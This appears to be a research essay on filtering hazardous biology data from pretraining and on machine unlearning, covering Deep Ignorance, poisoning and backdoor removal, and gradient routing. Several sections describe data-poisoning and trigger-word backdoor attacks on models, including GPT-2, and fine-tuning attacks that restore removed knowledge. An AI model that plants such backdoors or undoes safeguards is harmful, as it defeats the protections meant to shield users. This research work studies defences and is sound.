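In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents on biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens (word fragments) of general web text, then on 50 billion more in an annealing stage that included more specialised and instructional text.

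Their filter flags any document that contains two or more listed keywords, such as "pathogen". The strong filter drops every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The weak filter does the same with pretraining documents but passes flagged annealing documents to a small classifier, which lowered the share removed at that stage to 4.96%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute used for training. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, describe the filter as having 98% recall and 44% precision, so it catches nearly all the hazardous documents, but more than half of what it removes is harmless.

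The usual test of knowledge related to biological weapons is WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions with four options each. The unfiltered model scored about 50%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also had the models judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss of general knowledge outside biology.

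The knowledge was also hard to restore by fine-tuning. After 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of hazardous scientific text, the filtered models still resisted relearning better than models with safeguards added after training. Attackers can usually undo such safeguards within a few hundred steps. One of them, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text. It did about as well as filtering on direct questions, but fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles quickly undid it, while the filtered models' scores did not change under the same fine-tuning.

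By August 2025, several leading developers had publicly mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed or how they judged the result. Shilov and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, have since published numbers for a much smaller model, with 254 million parameters and trained on English Wikipedia. Their weak filter removed biology articles, and their strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Restoring the original performance on biology took 85 million tokens of fine-tuning after weak filtering and 92 million after strict filtering, which suggests that the model also learns a little biology from articles in neighbouring fields.

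### Which training runs deletion could replace

Certified deletion can't replace any of these pretraining runs today. The models in *Deep Ignorance* have about 600 times as many parameters as the largest network with a certificate, and even that certificate was too loose to limit the error of an influence estimate. Sharded training wouldn't help either, because the 8% of documents to be removed would be scattered at random across all the shards, so every shard's model would need retraining.

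The two filtered models use the same pretraining documents and differ only in the annealing stage, so the company can train both from one checkpoint saved after 500 billion tokens. Training the second model then takes an eleventh of a full run. Reusing the checkpoint is exact because neither model has seen any of the annealing documents at that point. The unfiltered and strongly filtered models share no checkpoint, so comparing them takes two full runs.

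Gradient-based attribution is a possible substitute if the company wants to compare many filters. Each MAGIC measurement takes as much compute as three to five training runs, so it would start to save compute at about that many filters. Its estimates might be poor, however, because it adds up separate effects, and thousands of papers about the same few viruses repeat one another.

Uncertified unlearning can also mislead a company about the effects of filtering, even when the scores look right. Circuit breaking would have predicted reasonably well how filtered models answer direct questions, but very poorly how they respond to fine-tuning. Shilov and colleagues found a similar gap with RMU, a method that corrupts a trained model's internal representation of the unwanted material. The RMU model's biology knowledge came back after 13 million tokens of fine-tuning, about a seventh of what the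 strictly filtered model needed. An analyst who used RMU to predict the effect of strict filtering would therefore greatly underestimate how well that effect withstands fine-tuning.

### Poisoned data when the company knows all of it

In a poisoning attack, someone alters or plants training examples to change how the model behaves. If the company can list every poisoned example, retraining on the rest removes the attack. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, gave eight uncertified methods the complete list and tested whether they could remove the attack with at most 10% of the original training compute.

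The models were a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 language model fine-tuned on film reviews. The attacks altered between 1.5% and 2.5% of the training data. One made the image classifier mislabel chosen test images, and another made GPT-2 give the attacker's answer to any review containing a trigger word. A third, indiscriminate attack lowered accuracy across all images. In a fourth, Pawelczyk and colleagues added random noise to some training examples and recorded it. The noise hardly affects the model's answers, but a correlation between the noise and the model's gradients shows that traces of the examples remain.

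None of the eight methods removed all of these attacks. The table shows the results for the indiscriminate attack with 1,250 poisoned images, after ten passes through the data.

| | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 69.6% |
| Retraining | 89.2% |
| Gradient descent on the retained set | 86.7% |
| SCRUB | 84.2% |
| Further training of the last layers only | 63.8% |
| Last layers retrained from scratch | 43.3% |
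| Gradient ascent on the poisoned images | 10.0% |

SCRUB trains a model to move away from its old answers on the forget set while keeping them on the retained set. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that it completely fails against indiscriminate poisoning, but their figures show it recovering about three-quarters of the lost accuracy. Gradient descent recovered 87%, but it usually failed against the targeted and noise attacks, even though overall accuracy remained competitive. A company that checked only accuracy would have released a model that still mislabelled the attacker's chosen images. The standard membership-inference test was also misleading, since most methods did well on it even though the noise attack revealed remaining traces of the data.

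Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on linear models. The first is that removing poisoned examples requires a larger change in the parameters than removing the same number of ordinary ones. The second is that this change lies mostly in directions that gradients from clean data don't cover, so further training on clean data does little to produce it.

In Guo and colleagues' regression example, which is an extreme case, no retained example has a gradient for the weight w₃ once the company deletes the third example, so gradient descent would never change it from 3. Weights that respond only to an attacker's trigger may behave similarly, because clean images never contain the trigger. The company can shrink such weights with a penalty or, as Pawelczyk and colleagues recommend, use the gradients of the poisoned examples as well.

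Later results are mixed. *MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods, also assumed that the company had found all the poison. All but five methods removed a backdoor, a hidden response to a small patch in the image, while keeping accuracy high. When the attack flipped labels, several methods improved test accuracy but left the attack working. FCS and NIU, two of the five methods that did badly on backdoors, were among the best on flipped labels. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* had earlier found that none of its methods could sufficiently repair a network trained on 10,000 flipped labels.

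*The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports that slightly altered test inputs can reveal differences between an unlearned model and a retrained one even when nobody has poisoned the training set. A company that uses an uncertified method should therefore test for the specific behaviour it wants to remove, using both original and altered inputs.

An attacker can also target certified deletion. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes an attack by Marchant and colleagues in which the attacker plants training examples that cause unusually large errors when the company deletes them. In a method like that of Guo and colleagues, noise can hide only a limited amount of error, so the company has to retrain more often. The certificate remains valid, but deletion loses much of its speed advantage over retraining.

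### When the company knows only part of it

Companies that train on web data will rarely find every bad example. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu et al., 2024) studied how well deletion works when the forget set contains a random share of the bad examples, ranging from 10% to 100%.

For CIFAR-10, they poisoned 500 of the 50,000 training images by turning a few corner pixels white and giving them all the same label. In a separate test of mislabelling, they swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs. They measured accuracy on new images with the white pixels in the first test, and on new images of cats and dogs in the second.

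Retraining gradually repaired the mislabelling as the known share of bad images grew. It did not help against the poison until the company knew at least 80% of the poisoned images. If the company finds and removes 350 of the 500, the remaining 150 are still enough to teach the model the backdoor, although they make up only 0.3% of the data.

The 350 images have almost no group influence on the backdoor, because the model behaves the same without them. An analyst who measured this influence perfectly, by retraining, might therefore conclude that the images were harmless. As with two identical documents, the influence appears only when the company removes enough such images together, which here takes hundreds.

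One uncertified method, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), did much better than retraining at removing the backdoor. SSD shrinks the parameters that matter far more for the forget set than for the retained set. It removed the backdoor even when it was given only 50 of the 500 poisoned images. Goel and colleagues found that a few parameters were up to about 800 times as important for the poisoned images as for the rest, so SSD could identify them. SSD achieved nothing on the confusion between cats and dogs, which was spread over many parameters.

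SSD also lowered accuracy on other images by an average of 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 points on CIFAR-100. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) introduced a version of SSD that handles outliers better and reduced the average accuracy loss in the paper's own tests from 5.68% to 1.41%.

SSD's success in removing the backdoor would count as a failure under the definition of certified unlearning. With only 50 poisoned images in the forget set, practically every retrained model has the backdoor, so a certified method must produce models that nearly always have it too. A stricter certificate makes this more certain. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) notes that a retrained model isn't the gold standard when unidentified bad data remains.

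The company could use the examples it has found to search for the others. Goel and colleagues warn that this may be impossible when it has few examples and the manipulation is subtle. But if the search succeeds, ordinary deletion becomes useful again, since the forget set is complete.

### Hazardous knowledge and the value of equivalence

A perfect certificate guarantees that the model is equivalent to one trained without the forget set. That is enough to remove a backdoor if the company has listed every source of it, because ordinary data doesn't teach a model to respond to an attacker's secret signal. It may not be enough to remove hazardous knowledge, because a model may still derive a laboratory method from textbooks, patents and news reports after the company has deleted every paper that describes it in full. Exact unlearning would leave that ability in place, just as retraining would.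 O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Cooper and colleagues on the conceptual and practical problems of using unlearning to suppress capabilities.

A model can also use knowledge that it doesn't hold in its parameters. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models 1,000 questions, each with a passage that contained the answer, and the models performed well. Circuit breaking made it harder for models to use such passages, so it complements filtering. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. Deleting information from the training data therefore provides limited protection if a search tool can still find it. However, O'Brien and colleagues note that someone with such a tool could search without the model.

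However, filtering has worked in at least one area, and equivalence to a filtered model is valuable wherever filtering works. The guarantee also covers what happens to the model later, because the certificate's two inequalities apply to any set of models, including the set of all models that would answer most of the hazardous questions after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning.

Suppose filtered models answer an average of 30% of the questions correctly after such an attack. With a certificate of ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, unlearned models would average at most 33% after the same attack. At ε = 1, the limit would rise to 74%, which would be of little use. These limits hold for any fine-tuning method, provided the attacker doesn't choose it using knowledge of the deleted data that the model no longer contains.

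The survey by Zhang and colleagues applies a similar idea to small changes in the parameters. It presents what it calls the first theoretical guarantee on how deeply certified unlearning removes knowledge. The guarantee limits how much someone can recover through such changes. In one experiment on a CIFAR-10 classifier, models unlearned with influence functions or gradient ascent responded to recovery attacks very differently from a retrained model. Only fine-tuning on the retained set gave results similar to retraining.

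The reply depends on evidence that filtering works for the knowledge in question. *Deep Ignorance* provides this evidence for one area of biology, but its tests measure factual knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon. A company that wanted the same evidence for its own larger model would have to train a filtered version, and could then release that version instead of using unlearning. Certified deletion would therefore be most useful if results from smaller filtered models reliably predicted results for larger ones.

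### When the model has shaped its own training data

Retraining can also bring back deleted behaviour if the model itself produced some of the retained data. *When Unlearning Fails* (Ding, Huang and Dong, 2026) studied this in simulated robots that keep learning after deployment. Each robot attempts tasks with the current model, keeps recordings of successful attempts, and trains on them. Five groups of robots, called clients, keep their recordings separate and share only updates to the model.

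In an experiment by Ding and colleagues, a deletion request was made after five rounds of training, covering certain recordings, all of one client's data, or all recordings of one task. Over the next eight rounds, they measured how often the model still performed the deleted behaviour, as a share of how often it had done so before the request. They compared ordinary retraining with an "oracle", a model trained without the data to be deleted (the forget set) or any data collected by a model that had learned from it. The table shows the averages for a model with one billion parameters.

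| | Certain recordings | One client | One task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on the retained set | 0.93 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Oracle | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| MUTE, their own method | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

When the request covered a whole task, retraining restored the behaviour completely, but the oracle never performed it. The retained recordings included later data from the model, which had carried the skill over from the deleted recordings. In a further test, keeping just 20% of the affected recordings raised the figure for retraining to 0.989. When the request covered only certain recordings, even the oracle kept 62% of the behaviour, presumably because ordinary retained recordings of the same task taught it.

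MUTE erases the behaviour from the model and then sets aside retained recordings that its score marks as affected. The score was barely better than chance at identifying affected recordings, but MUTE worked because its threshold excluded almost everything collected after the forget set had entered training. When the request covered certain recordings, MUTE also reduced the behaviour below the oracle's level, suppressing the skill more than removing the data would have. This may be acceptable for safety, but it would lead an analyst to overestimate the data's influence. MUTE sometimes reduced success on other tasks as well. When the request covered one client's data, the model succeeded in 41% of attempts, compared with 56% after retraining.

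A language model can have the same problem if the company used it to write practice answers for later training, because some answers may repeat the wrong dose from the twelve documents. Deleting only the documents would leave those answers in the retained set, and a certificate would guarantee equivalence to a model still trained on those answers. The company should include the answers in the forget set, or return to a checkpoint from before training on the documents and generate new answers.

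### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

The company can prepare for deletion by keeping hazardous knowledge in a separate part of the network. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by masking gradients. Normally, each training example's gradient updates every parameter. The method blocks or reweights parts of the gradient depending on the example, so that chosen examples update mainly a chosen part of the network. After training, the company deletes that part.

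In one test, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, which came to 20% of the data. They added extra neurons to the network, directed learning from certain words in the forget set to those neurons, and deleted them after training. A few steps of fine-tuning on the retained stories repaired the damage caused by the deletion. When only some of the forget set was labelled, the method removed the unwanted knowledge better than filtering did. It also worked in a model with 700 million parameters.

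Filtering misses unlabelled examples, but gradient routing can still capture part of what a model learns from them. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues directed only the word "California" to one position in a model's internal activations. Related words such as "Sacramento" and "Oregon" became associated with the same position, although the masks did not apply to them. They call this absorption. Once part of the network handles a topic, other examples on that topic tend to use and update it too.

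Shilov and colleagues developed a variant called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which masks the gradients of the parameters themselves. Examples labelled as hazardous update only the removable parameters. Examples labelled as safe train the network with those parameters set to zero, so it learns to work without them. Uncertain examples train the whole network as usual.

They first tried to remove Spanish from a model with 64 million parameters trained on stories in English and Spanish. When some Spanish stories were unlabelled, SGTM removed more Spanish than either filtering or the original gradient routing, but the model did worse in English than with filtering. Across models with 8 to 64 million parameters, less knowledge from unlabelled Spanish stories leaked into the permanent parameters of larger models. That trend is promising, but even the largest of these models is about a hundred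 times smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*.

In the Wikipedia test, SGTM removed more biology knowledge than either the weak or the strict filter at the same performance on other topics. It needed about 6% more compute to reach a given level of general performance. Restoring that knowledge took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, as many as after strict filtering.

SGTM would be close to exact unlearning if the company labelled every example and the optimiser did not update the permanent parameters or the word embeddings during hazardous examples. The permanent parameters would then learn only from safe examples, with the removable parameters switched off, which is the same as training a slightly smaller network on the retained set. In the Spanish test, however, 75% of the English stories were unlabelled and trained the full network, so what the removable parameters had learned from Spanish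 could affect the permanent ones. Absorption depends on such unlabelled examples, so the company gives up the exact guarantee in return for protection against missed labels.

| | Do the permanent parameters learn from labelled hazardous data? | Hazardous data without a label | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | No | Stays in the model | One training run per filter |
| Sharded training | No, if the company retrains or drops the affected shards | Stays in the other shards | One model per shard |
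| Separately trained experts | No | Stays in the public expert | Extra parameters for each dataset |
| SGTM | Indirectly, through unlabelled examples | Partly absorbed by the removable parameters | About 6% more compute |

A company that wants to know how filtering would affect its model could train once with SGTM and compare the model before and after deleting the removable parameters. Because of absorption, the deletion would also remove knowledge learned from unlabelled documents on the same topic. If many biology documents had no label, the comparison would overstate how much knowledge the model would lose from filtering only the labelled ones. The additional loss is useful if the company's goal is to remove the knowledge.

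The company also has to choose the topic before training. It could set aside parameters for virology, but not for twelve documents that gave the wrong dose for a drug, because nobody suspected the error yet.
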